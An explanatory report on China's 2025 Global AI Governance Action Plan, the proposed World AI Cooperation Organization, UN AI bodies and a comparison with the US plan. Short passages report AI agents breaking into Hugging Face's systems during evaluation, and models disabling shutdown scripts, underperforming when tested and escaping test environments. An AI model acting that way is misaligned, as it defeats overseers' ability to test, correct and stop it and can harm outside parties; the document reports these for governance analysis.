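# China's 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan and the World AI Cooperation Organization

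## The July 2025 announcements and what led to them

The Global AI Governance Action Plan (the Action Plan) is a thirteen-point document on international cooperation in artificial intelligence. A government-sponsored conference in Shanghai published it on 26 July 2025, three days after the White House released its own AI Action Plan (the US plan). At the conference's opening, China's premier, Li Qiang, also proposed a new international organisation for AI. The Action Plan is still only a text, with no members or staff. The organisation is now called the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and 29 countries signed its founding treaty on 16 July 2026, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

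### The conference

The World AI Conference (WAIC) is China's main public event for AI, part trade fair and part diplomatic meeting. Shanghai has hosted it every year since 2018, according to *Li Qiang Attends and Addresses the Opening Ceremony* (2024) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. It gained political importance in 2024, when the government first held a meeting of ministers there and Li Qiang, the country's second-ranking official, gave the opening speech. Nobody that senior had attended before, according to *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China and had staff at the 2025 conference.

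The 2025 conference ran from 26 to 28 July. More than 800 companies took part, most of them Chinese, though Tesla, Alphabet and Amazon also came (Cyprus Mail, 2025). Attendance figures vary widely. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *2025 World AI Conference* (2025) lists 1,572 guests from 73 countries and regions, while *Global Solidarity in the AI Era* (2025), from the UN's intellectual property agency, WIPO, gives more than 1,200 people from over 40. The guests included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Anne Bouverot, the French president's envoy for AI. Bouverot called for a strong and inclusive global framework (Cao, *Nation boosts global AI governance*, China Daily, 2025).

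Attendance at the ministers' session, the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance, is the figure that matters for diplomacy. WIPO counted more than 40 countries and international organisations there, while Concordia AI counted over 30 besides China. Both figures include organisations, so the number of governments was lower, possibly much lower. Concordia AI's impression was that the session dealt mainly with cooperation among developing countries and produced no immediate results.

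Besides the Action Plan and Li's proposal, the opening ceremony included four smaller launches. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025) lists a research and policy centre for AI governance, a collection of case studies on the use of Chinese AI abroad, an open-source cooperation initiative, and MAZU, a Chinese early-warning system for natural disasters that its developers want other countries to adopt.

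### The 2023 Initiative and what it left undone

The Action Plan develops the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping put forward in October 2023 (the 2023 Initiative). China later reprinted the full text in *Contribution by China to the CSTD 2025-2026 priority theme* (2025), a dossier for a UN commission on science and technology. The 2023 Initiative sets out broad principles. It says AI should be "people-centered", meaning that it should serve human wellbeing, and that countries should develop it "for good", which includes respecting international law and working together against misuse by terrorists and criminals. It calls for equal emphasis on development and security, and says that anyone who supplies AI to another country should obey that country's laws and stay out of its politics. It also says that all states, whatever their size or social system, have an equal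 right to develop AI, and it opposes "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures" that would stop them. This passage very likely refers to the United States, which it does not name but which had by then restricted the sale of advanced chips to China.

The 2023 Initiative also included some practical ideas, such as testing AI systems according to their level of risk and keeping them under human control. But it set no dates for carrying them out, provided no money, and made nobody responsible. China supported discussions "within the United Nations framework" about an international body to govern AI, but went no further.

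China filled in part of this during 2024. The UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese resolution on capacity building, which means helping a country gain the skills, computing power, data and institutions it needs to use and govern AI. WAIC issued a Shanghai Declaration that July. In September, China released a plan for capacity building with a separate section on what China itself would do. This section included a modest but verifiable promise to hold ten workshops and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025.

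### The United Nations process

Point 11 of the Action Plan ties it to work already under way at the UN. In 2024, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation, as an annex to a wider declaration called the Pact for the Future. The compact led to two new AI bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Neither existed yet in July 2025, so the Action Plan calls for support for "the establishment and early operation" of both.

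The General Assembly created the Panel a month later, on 26 August 2025. The Assembly appointed its 40 members, who serve as individuals and do not represent their governments. They are to write annual reports on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI outside the military field, according to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The reports are to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", meaning that the Panel assesses evidence and leaves the choice of policy to governments. The UN does not review or approve the Panel's findings. Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa are the first co-chairs.

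The Panel first met on 3 March 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). It released a preliminary report on 1 July. In the accompanying statement, quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio warned that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. In September, the Panel released a shorter brief about an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Panel concluded that stopping those agents did not guarantee that people could control more capable ones, and suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security between states.

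The Dialogue is the political half of the arrangement. Governments, companies, academics and civil society groups met for its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), the session produced a general call for inclusive and collaborative governance, and appeals to move from abstract ethics to implementation. In September, the Center on International Cooperation, a research centre at New York University, observed in *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) that governments and companies still did not agree on the risks, the safeguards, or who should set them. By November, new co-chairs were preparing the second session, according to the centre's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

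Both UN bodies that the Action Plan supports now exist and have produced some work. Neither can set binding rules for states, and neither is responsible for training engineers or building data centres. Chinese officials presented their proposed organisation as a way to fill that gap.

### Li Qiang's speech

The government released an official summary of Li's remarks but, as Concordia AI noted, not the full text. Geopolitechs (2025), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, translated the summary in full. In it, Li makes three suggestions.

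He first called on countries to make full use of existing AI and spread it more widely, and said China would share its experience and products, especially with the Global South (developing countries, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America). He then proposed cooperating on innovation through joint research and more exchange between companies and between specialists, and said China would do more in open source. Finally, he suggested that governments coordinate better on AI governance and agree "as soon as possible" on a global framework and rules with broad support.

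Li spoke only briefly about the balance between development and security. He said that the risks of AI had caused wide concern and that more consensus was urgently needed on how to weigh the two, but he did not say where he would strike the balance. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) gave machine hallucination (a model stating falsehoods as fact), deepfakes and "AI proliferation" as examples of risk. Li was firmer about control. Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for early formation of global AI governance framework* (2025) reported him as saying that AI must remain a tool that humans harness and control, however the technology changes.

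Li's speech was sharper than the official summary suggests. According to the Cyprus Mail, he complained of too few chips and of barriers to the exchange of talent, and said the technology risked ending up as an "exclusive game" played by a handful of states and firms. None of this is in the official summary. Li did not name the United States, but he repeated the 2023 Initiative's complaint in plainer words.

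Concordia AI found the main messages very similar to those of Li's speech a year earlier. The new element was the Chinese government's proposal to establish the organisation, which the summary covers in one sentence.

### The case for an organisation

The reasons came from other officials. Ma Zhaoxu, a deputy foreign minister, gave the fullest account at the High-Level Meeting that afternoon. WAICO, said Ma (2025), in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, would answer the calls of the Global South for help in closing the AI divide, and would show China's commitment to multilateralism, the practice of settling matters among many states together. He set three goals for it:

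- to be a platform "connecting supply with demand" and to remove barriers to the movement of what AI production needs across borders;
- to help developing countries build capacity, in line with the 2024 resolution and China's own plan of that year;
- to bring national strategies, rules and technical standards closer together, and so arrive gradually at a global framework.

These are the same as Li's three suggestions. China Daily's *Li to attend world artificial intelligence conference, meeting on global AI governance* (2025) shows that the foreign ministry had also announced them as the meeting's three topics before the conference opened. The government had evidently prepared the speech, the meeting and the proposal together. The practical arrangements were much less advanced. Shanghai was only being considered as the headquarters, on the grounds that China and the city had a "first mover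 advantage" in AI. Ma invited interested countries to join the preparatory work but gave no timetable, budget or voting rules. Concordia AI judged that there were too few details to assess the proposal's impact, which was fair at the time.

Ma also addressed the worry that a new body would compete with the UN. He said China would support the UN as the main channel for AI governance and WAICO would "complement" the UN's efforts. A Chinese-language summary in China Daily's *每日一词* (2025) gives the wording as a "useful supplement".

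This argument is more convincing for some goals than for others. It holds up fairly well for training, infrastructure and matching suppliers with buyers, because the Panel and the Dialogue do none of these things. A developing country that wants computing power gets little from a scientific report. China also has an obvious commercial interest, since it had the most products on show in Shanghai and would be the natural supplier, but aid and export promotion often go together and the recipients may still gain.

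The claim is weaker for rules and standards. Working towards a global framework for AI is close to the Dialogue's purpose, and point 8 of the Action Plan assigns technical standards to existing organisations such as the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. China had also changed its approach without explaining why. In 2023 it wanted discussions on an international institution inside the UN, but in 2025 it offered to work out the arrangements for the new organisation with any countries interested in joining. This route is faster because the founding countries do not need agreement from states that object, but the resulting body speaks only for its members. The Action Plan, released the same day, does not mention the new organisation.

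### The Action Plan's legal standing

Accounts differ on who issued the Action Plan. The official English text, *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025), opens with the statement that the conference "published" it. China Daily wrote that the conference "adopted" it, and Ma thanked all countries for contributing to its adoption, wording that suggests a negotiated document. *China issues action plan for global AI governance* (Zhang and Chen, 2025), in the Communist Party newspaper Global Times, reported that China had issued it.

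The Action Plan has no signatories, no record of a vote, and no provision for signature or ratification, the steps by which states normally consent to be bound by a treaty. It does not commit China to anything either. The plan lists many things that "we need to" do but never defines "we". None of its thirteen points names China, and it has no counterpart to the section on China's own actions in the 2024 capacity-building plan. Concordia AI identified a further weakness in that the plan was issued under the conference's name rather than directly by the central government, and no ministry or agency has been publicly assigned to carry it out.

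The Chinese government clearly stands behind the Action Plan as policy, not just as a conference paper, although it has taken on no obligation. The foreign ministry carries the plan on its website, and in November 2025 China included it with the 2023 Initiative in the dossier for the UN commission, as part of its national contribution.

In the ministry's English version, AI is "an international public good", but in the Chinese text of the dossier it *can* be one, and Geopolitechs translated the phrase as "potential". This discrepancy could matter in a treaty, where the parties would normally specify which language prevails. It doesn't matter here because no state has a duty that depends on the wording.

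The Action Plan is therefore best read as a negotiating position. It is good evidence of what China wants on the international agenda and of the language its diplomats will use in other meetings, but it doesn't reliably show what China or anyone else will do. Its statements about sharing technology or testing for risk should count for little until a budget, a law or a treaty article backs them up.

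## What the Action Plan says on safety, open source and development

The Action Plan starts from six principles. AI should do good and serve humanity, respect national sovereignty, fit development goals, be safe and controllable, and be fair and inclusive, and countries should cooperate openly. The English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has no rule for when these conflict, such as when a government cites its sovereignty to refuse a safety test. Thirteen one-paragraph points follow, most of them about building AI and using it more widely.

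| Subject | Points |
|---|---|
| Building and spreading AI | 1 (opportunities), 2 (innovation), 3 (use across industries), 4 (infrastructure), 6 (data), 7 (energy and environment), 9 (use by the public sector), 12 (capacity building) |
| Open source | 5 |
| Safety | 10 |
| Standards and institutions | 8 (technical standards), 11 (the UN process), 13 (dialogue among companies, researchers and officials) |

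### Safety measures

Point 10 begins with risk assessment, which means identifying early what harm an AI system could do and choosing ways to prevent or respond to it. The aim is a safety framework that most countries would recognise. The point also calls for "categorized and tiered management", which means sorting AI systems by type and degree of risk and setting stricter requirements for the riskier ones. A music recommender, for example, would face lighter rules than software that runs a power grid. The plan doesn't set out any tiers or criteria for creating them, but it does propose a system for testing and evaluating AI, which any tiers would depend on.

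Other measures apply once a system is in use. Governments and companies would share information about threats and develop emergency responses, much as computer security teams warn one another about software flaws. A traceability system would let investigators trace an output to the AI service that produced it, and perhaps to the user, although the plan doesn't specify what the records would contain or who could see them. Point 10 also includes more investment in research and better interpretability, which is the ability to work out why a model produced a given result. Governments can't simply require interpretability, because it is still largely an unsolved scientific problem, but they can fund research on it.

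The remaining safety provisions are in points 8, 9 and 12. Point 8 calls for faster work on technical standards for security and ethics, and for the removal of algorithmic bias. Under point 9, public bodies that use AI in services such as healthcare, education and transport would regularly assess its safety. This is the closest the plan comes to a duty, since it identifies who should act, on which systems and (loosely) how often. Point 12 includes "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment", through which countries would accept each other's tests. A country without its own testing laboratory could gain a lot from this, but only if governments agree on the tests and trust each other's testers.

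Sixteen months later they had made little progress, according to Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. Qing writes that states still have no basis for recognising each other's audit standards or risk classifications, partly because they prioritise fairness, safety and development differently.

### What the plan leaves out

The plan does not mention catastrophic risk, loss of control (a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system), military use or human rights. It does not treat frontier models (the most capable ones at a given time) as a separate class, or set capability thresholds (levels of ability at which a developer would have to add safeguards or stop). The preamble mentions "controllability", but none of the thirteen points develops it. The plan says less on this subject than the 2023 Initiative,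 which at least included human control and misuse by terrorists.

The Action Plan sets no deadlines. The only year in its thirteen points is 2030, which appears in the name of the UN's development agenda. The plan names several international bodies but makes none of them responsible for a safety measure.

Chinese regulators were already working on some of these subjects. In September 2025, about seven weeks after the Shanghai conference, two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. One of them was TC260, a committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) counts nearly thirty risks in the framework. The framework warns that extremists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and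 recommends keeping such material out of training data. To prevent loss of control, it recommends that humans keep the final decision at critical stages, and that AI systems have "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Unlike the Action Plan, it also gives criteria for grading AI systems into tiers, based on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for, and on what scale. Ten days after the framework's release, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading.

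The framework is not binding either, but Chinese regulators tend to turn such guidance into binding standards quickly. They released the first version in September 2024 and put standards for labelling AI-generated content into effect in little over a year. This gives the framework more practical weight than the Action Plan.

Sheehan and Singer, who work at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in Washington, think the framework's main audience is domestic. TC260 released it during a Chinese cybersecurity week. At the UN a week later, China presented a different document, the "AI+ International Cooperation Initiative", about spreading AI through the economy. A difference in audience would explain the gaps in the Action Plan fairly well. China gave its own regulators and engineers a detailed account of severe risks, and offered development to foreign governments, many of them short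 of computing power. The framework came with an official English translation, so China was not hiding the risks. The Action Plan may also have left out whatever might start an argument at a conference, as military use probably would have.

### Chinese officials and severe risk since 2025

Since then, Chinese leaders have spoken more openly about severe risk. Xi Jinping opened WAIC himself in July 2026 and called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control" (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). He also spoke of the need to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". MIRI, an American institute that researches risks from advanced AI, puts this line first in its collection of such statements, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

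The framework has changed too. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes models that disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, deliberately performed worse when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. It calls for research towards agreed norms on catastrophic risk. But it still ranks innovation first, and its list of safety risks includes foreign export controls, because they could cut off supplies of chips and software. "Safety" in a Chinese policy document can therefore cover access to American hardware as well as the behaviour of models. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 issued the two earlier versions to carry out the 2023 Initiative, so the framework and the Action Plan have the same declared origin.

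The *Qiushi* essay of 16 November 2026 has the starkest language. Qing writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, one of the two Carnegie researchers, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post also cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view and not a change of policy, and that the essay doesn't call for slowing down.

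The second caution matters more, because the essay proposes mild remedies for the danger it describes. Qing recommends building trust on the least sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, before moving to harder ones. This may be the only realistic order when governments distrust each other, but it leaves cooperation on the gravest risk until last. China's official messages have also varied. Only two months earlier, it had dismissed American warnings about AI destroying humanity as "fearmongering", according to the Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), which argues that Beijing worries more about people using AI to tear society apart. The essay is good evidence that Chinese officials may now discuss extinction in public, but weak evidence that they will accept limits on Chinese developers.

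The US and China, the two largest AI powers, have discussed military use of AI. After Xi met Donald Trump in November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. jacquesthibs notes that China's record of the meeting is short and adds little.

### Open source

Point 5 proposes cross-border open-source communities, in which developers share and improve the same software, and "secure, reliable" hosting platforms. The stated benefits are lower costs of entry and less duplicated investment. A "compliance system" would presumably cover matters such as licences and legal responsibility, and technical safety guidelines would cover how the communities handle risky material. The plan also favours compatibility between products and the sharing of technical documentation, including for APIs, the interfaces through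 which one program uses another.

Two details limit the plan's openness. Point 5 does not mention model weights, the trained parameters a developer needs to run and modify a model independently. The plan also limits the open flow of technology to "non-sensitive" resources. It does not define "sensitive" or set a procedure for deciding what is, so under the sovereignty principle each government would presumably decide for itself, and the United States could use the same wording to justify its chip controls.

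Misuse is the harder problem. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, which appeals to countries that cannot afford to train their own or do not want to depend on a foreign company's servers. Criminals can download it too. According to Sheehan and Singer, Framework 2.0 contains China's first authoritative discussion of this risk, including a warning that open models make it easier to train "malicious models". It proposes stronger assessment of how flaws spread from base models, a response they found unsatisfying. The Action Plan's own measure against misuse is traceability, which works poorly for open-weight models because a person running one on a private computer leaves no record with any service.

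Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, faced this problem in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that, amid growing fear of AI-powered hacking, the company was about to release Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it called its most capable open-weight model in its size class. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data before it released the weights. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement, and the new model was still far better at hacking.

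Removing the data is harder to undo than the more usual method, which is to train a model to refuse harmful requests. Anyone who holds the weights can reverse that training. TC260 lists this among the weaknesses of open models, along with the developer's inability to repair every copy after release. An attacker with enough skill could still train the model on the missing material, and general programming ability also carries over to hacking, which is probably why the score stayed so high. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) dates the release of the weights to 4 November, after which Moonshot could not recall them.

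Point 5 did not require Moonshot to do this or help it decide how much to remove. The technique resembles Framework 2.0's advice on weapons data, applied to hacking. British and American government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly tested an earlier Kimi model in July 2026, before the planned release of its weights (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Point 12 envisages this kind of cross-border assessment, but the two institutes carried it out without using any of the plan's mechanisms.

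### Development

The development points address an imbalance between rich and poor countries. A few developed countries have 87% of large AI models, 86% of AI start-ups and 91% of the venture capital, according to World Bank figures that Qing cites. Poorer countries often lack reliable power, data centres and text in their own languages to train models on.

Points 1 to 3, the most general, cover joint research, fewer "technology barriers" (very likely a reference to export controls, among other things), and the use of AI in fields from manufacturing to poverty reduction. "AI Plus", in point 2, is the name of China's domestic programme for putting AI into every part of the economy. Wu (2025), in *From innovation to deployment*, sees this as the plan's central idea, with progress coming from using AI at scale because use generates data and experience that lead to better systems. This approach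 suits countries that want working products soon and have no prospect of building a leading model.

Point 4 covers physical infrastructure (clean power, networks, data centres and computing power) and includes support for the Global South. It also proposes unified standards for computing power, which could make it easier to compare and connect facilities that use different equipment. Point 6, on data, calls for shared datasets, more varied languages and sources, and privacy protection. It also calls for the "lawful, orderly and free flow" of data across borders. A government that requires permission for every transfer could claim that the flow is lawful and orderly even though it is not free.

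Point 7 proposes joint standards for AI's energy and water efficiency, along with low-power chips and more efficient algorithms. Such standards require someone to measure and publish consumption. Wu calls the pledges largely aspirational without transparent carbon accounting or independent verification, and criticises the plan's wider promises of inclusion as state-centred and lacking practical detail. Wu is otherwise sympathetic to the Chinese approach and teaches at Fudan University in Shanghai, which makes the criticism more persuasive.

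Point 12 covers capacity building, which point 11 ties to the UN's goal of closing the digital divide. Point 12 encourages "leading countries in AI" to build infrastructure and laboratories with developing countries, train people, create datasets, and introduce suppliers to buyers. It also includes public education in AI, with special attention to women and children. This is the only point that singles out the countries most able to help, though it does not require them to act.

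Whether such help makes a country more independent depends on what it receives. Yao (2026), in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, gives Malaysia as an example of "sovereign" AI, where a local company uses Chinese AI chips and open models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The models offer some independence, because Malaysia can keep and adapt its copies. The chips offer much less, since Malaysia will need replacements and China will presumably supply them. Wu asks more generally whether the approach reduces digital inequality or rearranges it to China's advantage.

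### What "AI for good" requires

The plan does not define its first principle, "AI for good and in service of humanity". It gives examples of good uses, such as healthcare, education and climate work, and ties them to the UN's development goals. Governments that disagree about censorship or surveillance can all support that list. The second principle, respect for national sovereignty, leaves each state to decide the matters on which they disagree. Citizens, users and developers can take part in the "multi-stakeholder" dialogue of point 13 but have no power to decide.

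Within China, the state decides which values AI models must follow. *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), from the American standards institute ANSI, points out that Chinese regulations require AI to align with "core socialist values". A Chinese chatbot that gives a politically forbidden answer breaks the rules, even if the answer is helpful. The Action Plan does not extend those values to other countries.

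The principle constrains how a model behaves only very weakly. The plan's provisions on bias concern what models produce, and those on interpretability and testing could help people check that output. But an engineer could not learn from the plan when a model should refuse a request, whether it should accept being shut down, or whose interests should prevail when a user and the public want different things. The principle mainly describes how states should cooperate. They should share AI, use it for development and not keep others from it.

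Xi went further in 2026 when he said that "humanity's common values" must shape the values of AI. He was talking about the models themselves, but he assumed an agreement on values that does not exist. Qing repeats the phrase but also writes that Western countries start from the individual while developing countries balance individual and public interests, and that states set different ethical limits on autonomous weapons, deepfakes and data.

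### What China has done since

On 17 July 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission (China's economic planning agency) and other departments released an AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan. It covers eight areas, which Xinhua lists as data, computing power, open source, applications, training, standards, safety and AI for good. Unlike the 2025 document, it is backed by a government agency. Its new elements include computing services for developing countries, secure "data spaces" for transferring data across borders, and joint work on the effects of AI on jobs.

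Much of the rest repeats the Action Plan. The full text, in Yicai's *国家发改委发布人工智能合作发展行动计划* (2026), includes the same open-source communities and compliance rules as point 5, and the same threat sharing, interpretability and open platforms as point 10. It contains no figures, budgets or deadlines. The section on AI for good adds the somewhat more specific aims of privacy, transparency and removing racism from algorithms, but no test for whether a system meets them.

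Xi's promises on the same day are easier to check. He said that over five years China will provide 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars for developing countries, set up AI application centres with six regional groupings, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and help 30 countries use MAZU, the disaster-warning system from the 2025 conference. The training comes to 1,000 places a year, or fewer than ten per country if spread over more than a hundred developing countries. That is too few to create a national workforce, but it could make a difference in a small ministry that has no AI specialists.

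Announcements are much better documented than delivery. An article from the World Internet Conference (2026), by a researcher at Fudan, mentions additional AI courses since the start of 2026 for Southeast Asian, Central Asian and Arab countries, but does not give the number of people trained or describe what they did afterwards. The July 2026 release came with ten case studies of Chinese AI cooperation abroad. The planning agency chose them, so they can show that projects exist but not how typical they are.

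Yao and a team at Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance give the most favourable assessment. They conclude that global AI governance has moved from principles to institutions, training and projects since the Action Plan. They have a stake in the plan, since their centre was launched alongside it at the 2025 conference. Their examples of Chinese action include several more initiatives and proposals, and one of the more tangible examples, DeepSeek's R1 model, came out six months before the plan. The new UN bodies are better evidence for their conclusion, although these bodies also originated before the plan.

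The review is more useful for judging what comes next. Yao argues that cooperation should go beyond equipment sales and short courses, and leave countries with their own computing infrastructure, language models and tools for safety testing. By that standard, the 5,000 training places are a modest start. Their value will depend on whether the trainees have computers and data when they get home.

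## How the American plan of the same week compares

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) is mainly a domestic policy document, with a final part on foreign policy. It is 28 pages long, including covers and contents, and its three signatories include Marco Rubio, who signed as national security adviser. Its first sentence places the United States "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The plan says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits.

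The plan has three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Each consists of short sections that explain a problem and recommend actions, often naming a lead agency. The law firm Akin, in *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025), put the number of recommended actions at over 100 and reported that White House officials expected to carry them out within six to twelve months.

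President Trump signed three executive orders the same day, and these have more force than the plan because they instruct agencies directly. One speeds up federal permits for data centres. Another, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Cleary Gottlieb's *White House Releases Action Plan Outlining America's Path to Global AI Leadership* warns that developers may struggle to comply, since models learn from text written by people with biases.

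The export order matters most for a comparison with China. It gave the commerce secretary 90 days to set up a programme for selling "full-stack" packages abroad (Federal Register, 2025). These packages combine hardware, data systems, models, cybersecurity and applications, so that a foreign government can buy a working system from one group of American companies. The order's stated aims include worldwide adoption of American technology and "governance models" (White House, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, 2025).

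### How often the US plan mentions China

Commentators disagree about how openly the US plan targets China. Just Security's *Dueling Strategies for Global AI Leadership* finds "overt references to China as an adversary", but the body of the plan uses the words "China" or "Chinese" only five times. Two are in a recommendation to test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. Two more are in the section on international bodies, one of them in its heading, "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies". The fifth is in a passage that contrasts China's rapid expansion of its power grid with American stagnation since the 1970s.

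None of these passages calls China an adversary, but the American plan refers to unnamed foreign "adversaries" about fifteen times, and few readers would doubt that the word mainly means China. The Chinese Action Plan names no country.

### The two plans side by side

| Subject | US plan | Action Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research and testing | Research on "AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness" | "a risk testing and evaluation system for AI" |
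| Open models | "create a supportive environment for open models" | "cross-border open-source communities" |
| Infrastructure and energy | "Build, Baby, Build!" | Clean power, with "energy and water efficiency standards" |
| Regulation | A private sector "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape" | "strengthen policy and regulatory coordination" |
| Exports and aid | Exports "to all countries willing to join America's AI alliance" | "assist the Global South in truly accessing and utilizing AI" |
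| International bodies | "counter authoritarian influence" | "take the U.N. as the main channel" |

The plans have more in common on safety than their tone suggests. Both favour interpretability research, better evaluation, sharing information about threats, and preparing for emergencies. The US plan is much more specific. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would lead the research programme. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, would examine frontier models for risks such as cyberattacks and help with making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The strictest safety measure in either plan is probably the US requirement on synthetic DNA. Institutions with federal research funding would have to order it from suppliers that screen both the sequences and the customers, and the government would enforce this instead of relying on promises.

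The American measures still leave most decisions to companies. CAISI would test frontier models "in partnership with" their developers, and the plan doesn't require companies to submit models or delay releases. The White House justifies interpretability research largely by military need, since commanders can't rely on unpredictable systems. Just Security's *The AI Action Plans* notes that the phrase "AI safety" never appears in the US plan, though the plan covers many of the same concerns under other names. Neither country's plan discusses loss of control as a danger, although the American one recommends research on control.

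Both governments want more open models, partly for influence. The White House says that open models could become global standards and so have "geostrategic value", and it wants leading ones "founded on American values". It would give academics and start-ups better access to computing power and let developers decide whether to release their models, without attaching any safety condition. China's Action Plan does propose safety guidelines for open-source communities, but gives no details.

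China is ahead in open-weight models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. He used benchmark scores from a single testing company, Artificial Analysis, so the gaps are approximate. Even so, the United States had not achieved its aim of leading in open models, although its companies made the strongest closed ones.

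Both plans call for more data centres and more electricity. The American plan would exempt many data centre projects from detailed environmental review, open federal land to them, and keep existing power stations from closing early. It rejects "radical climate dogma" but supports nuclear and advanced geothermal power. The Action Plan gives more weight to efficiency and to building in developing countries. Demand may override its preference for sustainability. *Dueling Strategies* cites critics who consider sustainable AI a contradiction when companies are building so fast.

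The plans differ more clearly on regulation. China's plan proposes neither deregulation nor specific new laws, while the White House would ask businesses which federal rules hinder AI and then revise or repeal them. It would also have agencies consider a state's AI laws when they award federal money for AI. Agencies should limit funding if a state's rules may make it less effective, but should not interfere with "prudent laws". *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* (Mok, 2025) exaggerates this proposal by describing it as a mandate to restrict funding. The White House does support some rules, such as its conditions for buying models. A contributor to Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* called the provision on ideological bias "remarkably heavy-handed" in a document mostly about removing regulation.

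The two plans differ most in what they offer other countries and on what terms. The American offer is commercial, with support from federal lenders such as the Export-Import Bank, and buyers must meet US security requirements. ChinaTalk's *China's New AI Plan* describes it as open to "allies only", which is slightly too narrow, because any country can apply to join the alliance. Partners are also expected to follow American export controls. If they supply restricted goods themselves, the plan suggests using secondary tariffs or the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US controls to some foreign goods made with American technology. The American plan has no equivalent to the Chinese plan's training programmes and joint laboratories for developing countries.

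The US plan calls on American diplomats to argue for innovation and American values in international bodies, and does not recommend leaving those bodies. According to the plan, many of their efforts have produced "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct, or have come under the influence of Chinese companies. For export controls, the plan favors agreements among smaller groups of countries over relying solely on multilateral treaty bodies.

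### Whether the comparison is fair

Much of the contrast comes from the intended readers. The White House was telling federal agencies what to do, so it could be blunt about rivals and precise about responsibilities. The Action Plan asks foreign governments to cooperate, and it would have failed if it had named enemies or assigned those governments tasks. The differences in tone and detail are therefore weak evidence of which government is more competitive or more serious.

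The Action Plan most closely matches the US plan's third pillar, which takes up only four pages. China offered wide access in general terms and put the UN at the centre, while the United States offered a more specific product to countries that accept its conditions.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, compares the US plan with a different Chinese document, the "AI Plus" policy of August 2025. In that policy, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, China's State Council (2025) instructed every ministry and province to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The policy sets penetration targets for new smart devices and AI agents of above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. ChinaTalk points out that there is no objective way to measure penetration, but expects the targets to spur ambitious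 officials anyway. The US plan sets no comparable targets, but gives more detail on which agencies would act and how.

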